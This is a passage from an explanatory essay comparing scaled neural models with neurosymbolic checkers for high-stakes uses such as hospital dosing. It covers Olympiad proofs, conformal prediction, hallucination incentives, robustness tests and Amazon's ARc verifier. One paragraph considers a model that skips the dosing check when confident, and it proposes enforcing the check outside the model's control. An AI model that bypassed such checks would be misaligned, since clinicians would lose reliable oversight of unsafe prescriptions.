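Mathematics is the best test of these claims so far, because systems with and without a formal checker have attempted the same problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems worth 7 points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried AlphaProof on that year's problems. People translated the problems into Lean, a network proposed steps, a search procedure explored them, and Lean checked the results. The network had been trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and was rewarded whenever Lean accepted a proof or disproof. AlphaProof solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, and some of the solutions took up to three days.

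A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had given the result a probability of 2.3 percent, while experts had given it 8.6 percent.

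General models overtook the specialised system on points and speed within a year, much as Sutton would have predicted. But formal methods had not reached their limit, since Harmonic, an American start-up, also solved five of the six 2025 problems with Aristotle, a system whose proofs Lean checks. People still had to grade the proofs written in ordinary language, with the Olympiad's coordinators grading Google's and three former medallists grading OpenAI's.

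DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also tried to replace the judges with a neural network. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, it trained one network to find faults in written proofs and used that network to train another to write proofs. The system reached gold level on the 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition. This is strong evidence that a neural grader can be useful. But the grader is not a sound checker, and the proof-writing network may learn to produce false proofs that it accepts.

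Research proofs need judges even more than Olympiad proofs do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, requires a solution to be published and then gives other mathematicians at least two years to look for mistakes. If the proof were written in Lean, they would need to read only the statement and the definitions, and models in 2026 can write formal proofs too. The Olympiad results support the view that a network can find proofs without symbolic help, but they give much less reason to trust those proofs unchecked.

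### Leaving the model to call the checker

Some advocates of scaling accept checkers but see no need for a special architecture. They expect a capable model to write a formula and call a solver when a problem requires it. Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta showed an early form of this in *Toolformer* (2023). They had a language model insert calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text, kept the calls that made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the result. The model learned both when and how to call the tools. The advantage for a hospital is that each new model can use the same solver without anyone redesigning the connection between them.

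Both camps claim credit for such systems. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent rise in METR's time horizons to code interpreters, verification and other symbolic tools around the models, and calls this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI. He may be right about the tools, but he doesn't measure their effect separately from that of better networks. Formal or automatic checks also matter in training. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers, and is harder to apply elsewhere. When the models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, though the newest model came close to their standard.

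The main safety weakness is that the model can skip the check. Suppose 1 draft prescription in 1,000 breaks the dosing rule and the model omits the check on 1 draft in 100. If the omissions are independent of the errors, 1 draft in 100,000 is both wrong and unchecked. But a model is more likely to omit the check when it is confident, and if it does so for half of the drafts that break the rule, 1 draft in 2,000 is both wrong and unchecked. The hospital can prevent this by having its ordering software check every draft, whether or not the model calls for a check. That requires no special architecture either, so the scaling camp can be right about network design even if the check belongs outside the model's control.

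### Conformal prediction

Neural systems can also come with a mathematical guarantee of their own. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a model's single answer into a set of answers C(X) that contains the true answer Y with at least a chosen probability:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the past cases and the new one is equally likely.

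Suppose a model reads clinical notes and gives probabilities for severe, moderate and mild kidney impairment. The hospital takes nine past patients whose true category it knows, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave the true category. The scores, in increasing order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. For α = 0.2 and n past cases, the hospital takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is the eighth, 0.60. The set for a new patient then contains every category with a probability of at least 0.40.

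If the model gives a new patient 0.50 for severe, 0.42 for moderate and 0.08 for mild, the set is {severe, moderate}, and a doctor should look at the case. If it gives 0.90 for severe, the set contains only severe. The new patient's score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks among the ten scores, and in eight of those ranks it is no higher than 0.60, so the set contains the true category at least 80 percent of the time.

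That 80 percent is an average over all patients. It would still be 80 percent if half the patients got a single category that was wrong 30 percent of the time, and the other half got larger sets that omitted the correct category 10 percent of the time. A hospital that acted automatically on single categories would be wrong in 3 of every 10 such cases.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee. Suppose the hospital opens a ward whose doctors use unfamiliar abbreviations, and the model gives the true category less than 0.40 for half of the patients there. The sets then contain the true category for only half of those patients, and the calculation doesn't show that coverage has dropped. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a partial remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method widens the sets a little after every miss and narrows them after every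 success. This brings the long-run error rate back to α, but it requires someone to find out the true answers, and it adjusts only after the extra mistakes have happened.

As with testing, a very small α requires a very large number of labelled cases. With fewer than 1/α − 1 cases, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, so the set has to contain every possible answer. Ruling out any answer at an error rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 labelled cases.

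Language models raise a further difficulty because nobody can list all possible texts. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Victor Quach and colleagues sample answers from the model until a calibrated rule indicates that at least one is probably acceptable. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), split an answer into separate claims and delete those whose confidence falls below a calibrated threshold. They could guarantee that everything left was correct for 80 to 90 percent of answers, while keeping most of the original text. Later that year, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès objected that the guarantee can hold on average but fail for particular topics, and that the filter can delete many true claims. Their version adapts the guarantee to the kind of question. These methods suit a first draft that a doctor will read, but an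 error rate of 10 percent is far too high for an unattended pump.

### Why models guess

A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), by Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that samples several answers to a question and abstains if their agreement falls below a threshold. Conformal methods set this threshold to bound the rate of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence.

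By default, models abstain too rarely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Their theory explains why such errors would occur even if the training data contained no mistakes. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid, by checking whether it assigns them a high probability. Generating valid text is therefore at least as hard as classifying it, and the generation error rate is at least about twice the classification error rate, minus some correction terms.

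Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would help with the sorting. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model after only its first stage of training will be wrong on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. The share of facts seen once matters because it estimates how many others the data missed entirely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, already relied on this idea. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the earlier framework counts any statement outside the range of the source documents as a hallucination, even if it is true. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacks.

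The result holds for any type of network, including models that reason or search. But it doesn't make hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator could answer what those cover and otherwise reply "I don't know". They blame later training and testing for the habit of guessing. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model asked for a birthday scores higher on average by guessing, even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

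Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points, and a model that is 85 percent sure does better to abstain. This is a cheap change that requires no symbolic part, and it is probably the scaling camp's best answer to everyday hallucination. For an error rate of one in a million the penalty would be 999,999 points, and the model would have to tell a case in which it is 99.99 percent sure from one in which it is 99.9999 percent sure. Only millions of labelled cases could show whether it can, and they would have to resemble the patients it meets next.

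## Do models still fail on unfamiliar problems as they grow?

New patients can differ from a model's test cases in several ways. The wording or numbers of a case may change while the steps to the answer stay the same, as when one nurse writes "severe renal impairment" and another "kidneys barely working". A case may be longer or deeper than the examples, as when a patient takes fifteen drugs but no training case had more than five. Familiar conditions may appear in a new combination. The training data may include thousands of pregnant patients and thousands with kidney failure, but hardly anyone with both. Or a hospital may install the model at a new site, where the population, equipment and record-keeping all differ.

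Advocates of scaling expect errors from all these kinds of distribution shift to shrink as models grow. Advocates of neurosymbolic systems think many of these errors come from how neural networks learn, so larger models and more data will only push them into rarer cases.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant facts

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, into templates with interchangeable names and numbers. They used the templates to generate 50 sets of 100 questions and tested 25 models on them. The steps to each answer stayed the same, but Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the difference was about 15 points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Most of the models also scored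 higher on the original questions than on typical new versions, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into their training data.

The spread between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gets each question right with probability 0.8, its score on 100 questions varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets are typically about 18 points apart. Desi Ivanova and colleagues raised this kind of objection in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). The average drop from the original questions was negligible for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

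When the researchers added irrelevant facts to the questions, accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65 percent in the worst case, and chance can't explain the drop. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant fact, generally didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

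Medical notes are full of facts that don't affect the dose, so this weakness would matter more in a hospital than sensitivity to names would. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on longer problems, using puzzles whose size they could increase one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The team gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini up to 64,000 tokens per answer and analysed 25 answers for each puzzle size.

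Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and was close to zero beyond that. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

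Small errors adding up don't fully explain the collapse. A model that solves the 31-move puzzle 95 percent of the time should solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 66 percent of the time if its error rate per move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 solved it 18 percent of the time. The first mistake typically came around move 40, so the models were making more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew.

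*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, was solving a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle when it made an illegal move, placing disk 5 on the smaller disk 3 at move 23. At move 63, its output stated that every disk had reached the last peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. A few lines of code that tracked the disks would have caught the mistake at move 23.

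Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. It argued that Apple had confused reasoning with the ability to type out thousands of moves. It also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, yet Apple had scored every answer to them as a failure. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together, and a three-person boat is too small for six or more pairs. The reply added that models did well in preliminary tests when they could write a program to print the moves for 15 disks. Such a program is short because it moves n disks by moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the n − 1 back on top of it.

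In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses this reply as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. The reply did have errors, but Apple's revised paper no longer includes Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks or River Crossing with six or more pairs. The objection about output limits is right for large puzzles, since 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens at about ten tokens per move. But the models also failed with eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens.

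Later tests support both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable puzzles, but still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. The large crossings may be easier than they sound, because a boat for four allows the same pattern of trips to repeat. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models made one move at a time and saw the new position after each, so they didn't have to write one huge answer, but their performance still collapsed.

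Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that having a model write a program would show nothing about it. They also asked how a model that cannot follow a sequence of steps could be trusted to coordinate several tools. Their reply is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but a hospital needs to know whether the whole system gets the right answer. A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of disks, so a model that writes one solves the problem of length by leaving the exact steps to ordinary software.

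Elliot Meyerson and colleagues took a different route in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a language model supplied the method and the current position and asked for only the next move. The system repeated the question until one answer was ahead by k votes. If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, the vote picks the right move with probability

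1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote fails about once in 100 million moves, so a million-move run has about a 99 percent chance of being perfect. This is good evidence against the idea that long chains of neural steps must go wrong. But the formula assumes that errors in repeated replies are independent, and a misunderstanding shared by most replies would win the vote. People also supplied the method and divided the task into single moves, which is much of what a symbolic planner does.

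### A robot that plays the Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzle, with numbered blocks instead of disks, to a simulated robot arm. They tested π0, an open vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written command directly into movements. They fine-tuned it on 300 recorded episodes, of which half were full three-block games and half started from random legal positions.

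Their neurosymbolic system learned from only 50 demonstrations of stacking moves. From these demonstrations, a solver inferred what must be true before each kind of move and what the move changes. A conventional planner then used those rules to find a sequence of moves, and small neural networks located the blocks and controlled the arm. The researchers also tested a second version of π0, which received the best possible plan one command at a time.

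| Task | π0 alone | π0 given the plan | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one block | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks (15 moves), not in training | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Most of the gap on three blocks has little to do with planning, although Marcus calls the result a vindication of Apple's paper. If π0 moves one block successfully 87 percent of the time, it should complete seven moves about 0.87^7 = 38 percent of the time, close to the 34 percent observed. The same calculation for the neurosymbolic system gives 93 percent, close to the 95 percent observed. Duggan and colleagues attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements, and the version of π0 that received a perfect plan did not finish any games.

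The four-block game is better evidence of a failure to generalize. The first move should put the top block in the middle, but both versions of π0 tried to put it on the right, as they had learned to do with three blocks. One did this despite an explicit command to use the middle, and its training had included commands of that form. The routine it had learned seems to have been too strong for a familiar kind of instruction to override in a new situation. A medical device that followed a routine instead of its instructions would be dangerous even if a doctor had approved the plan.

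The comparison is fair in some respects. The neurosymbolic system saw fewer demonstrations, never saw a complete game, and had no hand-written rules. It trained in 34 minutes, versus about 40 hours for π0, and used about 1 percent of the energy. More demonstrations might not have closed the gap. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced an earlier version of the system, other learning methods failed at the puzzle even with 500 complete demonstrations.

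But the researchers gave the system a structure that suits this puzzle. People labelled the transitions in its demonstrations, a separate detector found the blocks, and its controllers received each block's position relative to the gripper. The Tower of Hanoi is also ideal for a conventional planner because its rules are few and exact. Marcus concedes that the system is "purpose-built". The experiment covered only one vision-language-action (VLA) model and one puzzle, so Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* overgeneralizes when it attributes the failures to "standard VLAs". If the 78 percent comes from 50 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 87 percent.

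A general model can do some of the planning. When Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and goal, it produced the best plan in 84 percent of 50 trials and an invalid one in the rest, while two much smaller models never produced a valid plan. Size helped, but an error rate of 16 percent is high for such small puzzles, though misread pictures may account for part of it. In *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a robot completed the puzzle in several trials using a general model for planning and a scene graph, an explicit record of the objects and their arrangement.

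*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) compares models of different sizes more directly, in simulated homes. A vision-language model looks for the few facts a task needs and writes them in a formal planning language, and a search program then finds the actions. This method completed 94.5 to 99.5 percent of tasks in one simulator and 90.3 to 97.8 percent in another. A small model with the explicit action rules was more reliable than a much larger one that had to do everything itself. This is the best evidence here that a larger model does not replace explicit structure, but the simulators provide an exact list of possible actions, which a real home would not. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, are studying a similar combination for handling surgical instruments, where a robot has to keep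 track of which steps it has finished.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test. They replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers" and had a clinician check that this was now the right choice. They then gave six models both the original and modified versions of the 68 questions that passed.

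All six models did worse on the changed version, by between 9 and 38 percentage points. The two reasoning models dropped the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 63 right answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B dropped the most, from 55 to 29. This suggests that training models to reason makes them more robust, as advocates of scaling would expect.

Counting mistakes instead gives a different comparison. DeepSeek-R1 went from 5 mistakes to 11, o3-mini from 3 to 14, and Llama from 13 to 39. The change multiplied o3-mini's mistakes by nearly five and Llama's by three, even though o3-mini made far fewer mistakes than Llama on both versions. The counts are small, but they show how a model can lose fewer points than another and still have a test score that badly understates its error rate on unfamiliar cases.

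The changed questions are also inherently harder. A candidate can usually answer the original by recognizing one good option, but choosing "none" requires rejecting all the others. No doctors took the test, so the study can't separate this added difficulty from a weakness specific to language models.

Newer models do very well on ordinary exam questions. GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6 and 97.2 percent on 793 questions from Japan's national exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. But high scores on ordinary questions don't show that models can handle unfamiliar ones, since o3-mini got 96 percent of the unchanged MedQA questions right and still lost 16 points when the options changed. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) still describes models as strong on specialist exam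 questions and weaker at complex medical reasoning. It introduces a test whose questions can be regenerated, which makes memorized answers less useful.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues studied a change that edited exam questions can't reproduce, a move to another hospital. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two hospital systems. On new images from the same places, it ranked an image with pneumonia above one without it about 93 percent of the time, but at a third hospital system only about 82 percent of the time. Networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common in some places than in others. A network could therefore do well by recognizing the hospital, a clue that is useless or misleading elsewhere.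 The network was small by current standards, and the study doesn't show whether a large model would make the same mistake.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

Progress on unfamiliar problems has been much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in March 2026. It places an AI system in small game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. At launch, the highest-scoring frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the software the Foundation uses to connect every model to the games in the same way.

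The Foundation keeps the scored environments private, so the models could not simply have memorized solutions. The rise is strong evidence for the scaling camp, and it makes it risky to base an argument on a particular failure of today's models. But developers can study the public examples and train on similar games, so the format was more familiar by September than it had been in March. Better training may also have contributed more to the rise than model size did.

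GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with a different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. Much of the remaining weakness on the standard harness therefore seems to come from difficulty keeping track of a long game, which also tripped up the Hanoi players. However, a model working from hospital records has no simulator in which to try out doses and start again.

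### When a symbolic part meets something new

Symbolic systems fail on unfamiliar inputs too, especially when their vocabulary has no term for the input. Suppose the dosing checker recognizes drug D by its two brand names, and a manufacturer introduces a third. The rule doesn't apply to the new name, so the checker passes a dangerous dose, and the doctor sees that the prescription was formally checked. An unexpected physical state can cause the same problem. The robot's planner describes blocks as lying on an area or on another block, so it has no description for a block that has slipped and is leaning against its neighbour.

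A designer can make the checker refuse every drug name it does not recognize, although staff learn to ignore clinical rule systems that interrupt them too often. The ability to refuse is still an advantage over a neural network, which has no reliable way to detect that an input is unfamiliar. Conformal prediction does not provide one, because its guarantee also fails under distribution shift.

Systems can also fail where the network passes its findings to the logic. A planner that receives uncertain findings as simply true or false cannot tell which ones to recheck. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) compares a robot planner that keeps the probabilities with one that receives only definite facts, and the one that keeps probabilities did 18 percentage points better. The researchers adapted the weaker planner from a system built to answer questions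 about images, so one designed for planning might have done better.

Purely symbolic systems can also handle some new problems. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which a system infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The program searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved only 13.33 percent of the public puzzles, but at a cost of just $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard.

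### An experiment on size and shift

None of these tests isolates the effect of size, because newer models also differ in their data, training and tools. To settle the question, a developer would have to train a series of, say, five models by the same method, each with ten times the computation of the one before. Researchers would then need pairs of problems, in which one problem resembles the training data and the other has different wording, greater length, a new combination or records from a new hospital. They should keep only pairs in which people find both problems equally hard, so that they don't mistake a harder question for an unfamiliar one, as may have happened with the medical options. The problems would have to stay secret until training ended.

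Each model would take the test alone, with permission to write code, and with a fixed connection to a solver, using the same amount of computation in all three conditions. The solver should have no rules written for these particular problems, or the comparison would repeat the weakness of the robot experiment. The main measurement would be the ratio

R = error rate on unfamiliar problems / error rate on familiar problems

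Suppose the smallest model gets 10 percent of familiar problems wrong and 30 percent of unfamiliar ones, and the largest gets 0.1 and 0.3 percent wrong. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 0.2, but the ratio R is still 3. A hospital could accept that ratio by assuming its real error rate is three times the one it measured. If R fell to 1 for the models working alone, the gap would close and the scaling camp would be right about unfamiliar problems.

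If the largest model instead got 0.1 percent of familiar problems and 3 percent of unfamiliar ones wrong, R would have risen to 30. The model would do better than the small one on every test, but its scores on familiar problems would understate its error rate on unfamiliar ones by ten times as much. That would be a strong argument for a separate checker, provided that R stayed low with the solver attached. Testing each model on about 10,000 problems of each kind would be enough to distinguish these outcomes, since the largest model would get about 10 familiar problems wrong and either 10, 30 or 300 unfamiliar ones.

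## Can ordinary language be translated into logic reliably?

When a language model passes a problem to a solver, the solver checks only the formula it receives. Suppose the hospital's rule forbids the full dose of drug D in severe kidney impairment except during dialysis, and the model drops the exception in translation. The solver will then reject correct prescriptions for dialysis patients, even though its reasoning is valid. If a rule instead covers "moderate or severe" impairment and the model writes only "severe", the solver will approve overdoses for patients with moderate impairment. Researchers call a translation faithful if the formula means the same as the original text. A solver can't test this by itself, because the original text is not a formula.

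Three systems from 2023 established the basic approach to combining language models with solvers. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, translates a problem into one of several formal languages, runs a matching solver and returns any error messages to the model, which revises the formula. In SatLM, by Xi Ye and colleagues, the model only states the constraints, and an SMT solver finds the answer. LINC samples several translations of the same problem, runs a prover on each and takes a majority vote over the results. Error messages can expose a missing bracket, but not a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. A vote can catch some of these wrong meanings if most of the translations avoid them. An, Bayless and colleagues point out in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that such systems also translate the background facts and the question together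 for every problem, so nobody can review the facts in advance.

### How ARc checks an answer

An, Byron Cook and colleagues built Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which Amazon sells as a guardrail for chatbots. ARc translates a policy document into logic once and reuses the translation to check every answer.

A program first splits the document into short spans of text. A language model picks out the statements in each span that have a definite logical meaning and writes them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. Operators come first in SMT-LIB, so "if x, then y" becomes (=> x y). The model also declares the variables it needs and describes each one in ordinary language. If its output contains a syntax error, it gets the error back and tries again.

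ARc then merges the spans. Two spans may use different names for the same thing, such as "entry fee" and "admission price", or the same name for different things. ARc turns the variables into vectors, groups those with similar vectors and gives each group a single name. If two variables share a name but end up in different groups, it renames them. This step can introduce new errors. If ARc gave the scheduled and actual departure times of a flight the same name, for instance, a rule about delays would stop making sense.

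The merged rules form the policy model, M, which people can vet. Software points out contradictory rules and unused variables. Experts can read the rules in SMT-LIB or in English sentences that a program builds from fixed templates, which avoids introducing new language-model errors. They can also write test cases or have a solver generate them. The solver works out exactly what M implies for each generated case, so any wrong result must come from an error in the rules.

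When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C, using the variables in M. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so "r < 30" and "30 > r" count as the same. For each pair of P and C, it calculates the share of the translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. By default all three must do so, or ARc reports that the translation is ambiguous. Otherwise the solver compares the pair with the policy and returns one of four verdicts:

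| Verdict | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the policy |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The conclusion must be false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The conclusion must be true |
| Satisfiable | neither C nor ¬C follows | The conclusion could be true or false |

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". M ∧ P ⊨ C holds if C is true in every case in which M and P are both true. ARc counts only a Valid result as approval, and it tests for Impossible first because a contradiction entails everything. If the premises contradicted the policy, C and ¬C would both follow, and the answer would be both valid and invalid.

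### A senior at the park gate

An and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with a park's price list. Admission costs $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the final fee in credits, which cost $0.60 each, count as $1 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25 percent. A 10 percent tax applies to the "final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot tells her she doesn't have enough.

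| Step | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| After the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Money spent before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
| Money spent after tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with them she gets in with 6 cents to spare. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, both accepted the chatbot's answer. Both inferred, without calculating, that credits would cost her more because they reduce the discount. ARc returned Satisfiable, with one case in which she gets in and one in which she doesn't.

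ARc correctly withheld approval. But it would also have withheld approval from a plain "yes", the correct answer, because the rules and premises are also consistent with her buying no credits and staying outside. The answer would have to mention the credits to count as Valid.

The verdict also depends on how the translation treats the tax. ARc's calculation applies it to the $32.125 she spends. If the park taxes the full fee of $38.125, the tax is $3.81, she needs $35.94, and the chatbot's "no" is correct. Both readings of "final expense" are reasonable, and a solver can't determine which one is meant.

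### What 99 percent soundness means

For their main test, An and colleagues started with ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They made wrong answers from right ones by removing a condition, reversing the claim or combining contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 right answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. They ran each method three times on all 563, for 1,689 decisions per method. Nobody vetted ARc's policy models beforehand.

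Soundness here means 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. Precision is the share of approvals that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker approves.

| Checker | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
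| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Logic-LM | 210 | 33 | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| A checker that approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | none | 0% |

ARc's 99.4 percent is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, and most of those decisions were refusals. Of the 179 answers ARc approved, 10 were wrong, or about 1 in 18, which is the error rate that matters to a customer who receives an approved answer. ARc also refused 962 of the 1,131 right answers.

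This kind of soundness means little alone because, as the last row of the table shows, a checker that approves nothing gets a perfect score. A checker that approves everything would score 99 percent if only 1 percent of the chatbot's answers were wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they report recall alongside it. They say their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That probability is useful, but it depends on the chatbot's accuracy as well as on the checker.

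The most useful comparison is with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the policy and judged the answers directly. About 1 in 14 of its approvals was wrong. ARc's approvals were slightly more reliable, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 179 approvals come from three runs over the same questions. Most of ARc's lead in soundness comes from approving about a quarter as many answers as Claude did.

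A third of the answers in this test were wrong, so a larger share of both checkers' approvals would be correct with a more accurate chatbot. If only 5 percent of answers were wrong, and each checker kept its approval rates for right and wrong answers, about 1 in 160 of ARc's approvals would be wrong and about 1 in 120 of Sonnet's, compared with 1 in 20 answers with no checker. That reduction would be useful for a refund desk, but it is far from a formal guarantee, even though a solver produced every one of ARc's verdicts.

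LINC had the highest precision, but it couldn't turn the text into usable logic in 696 of the 1,689 decisions. Logic-LM failed in 1,149. ARc failed in only 5, which is a real engineering improvement.

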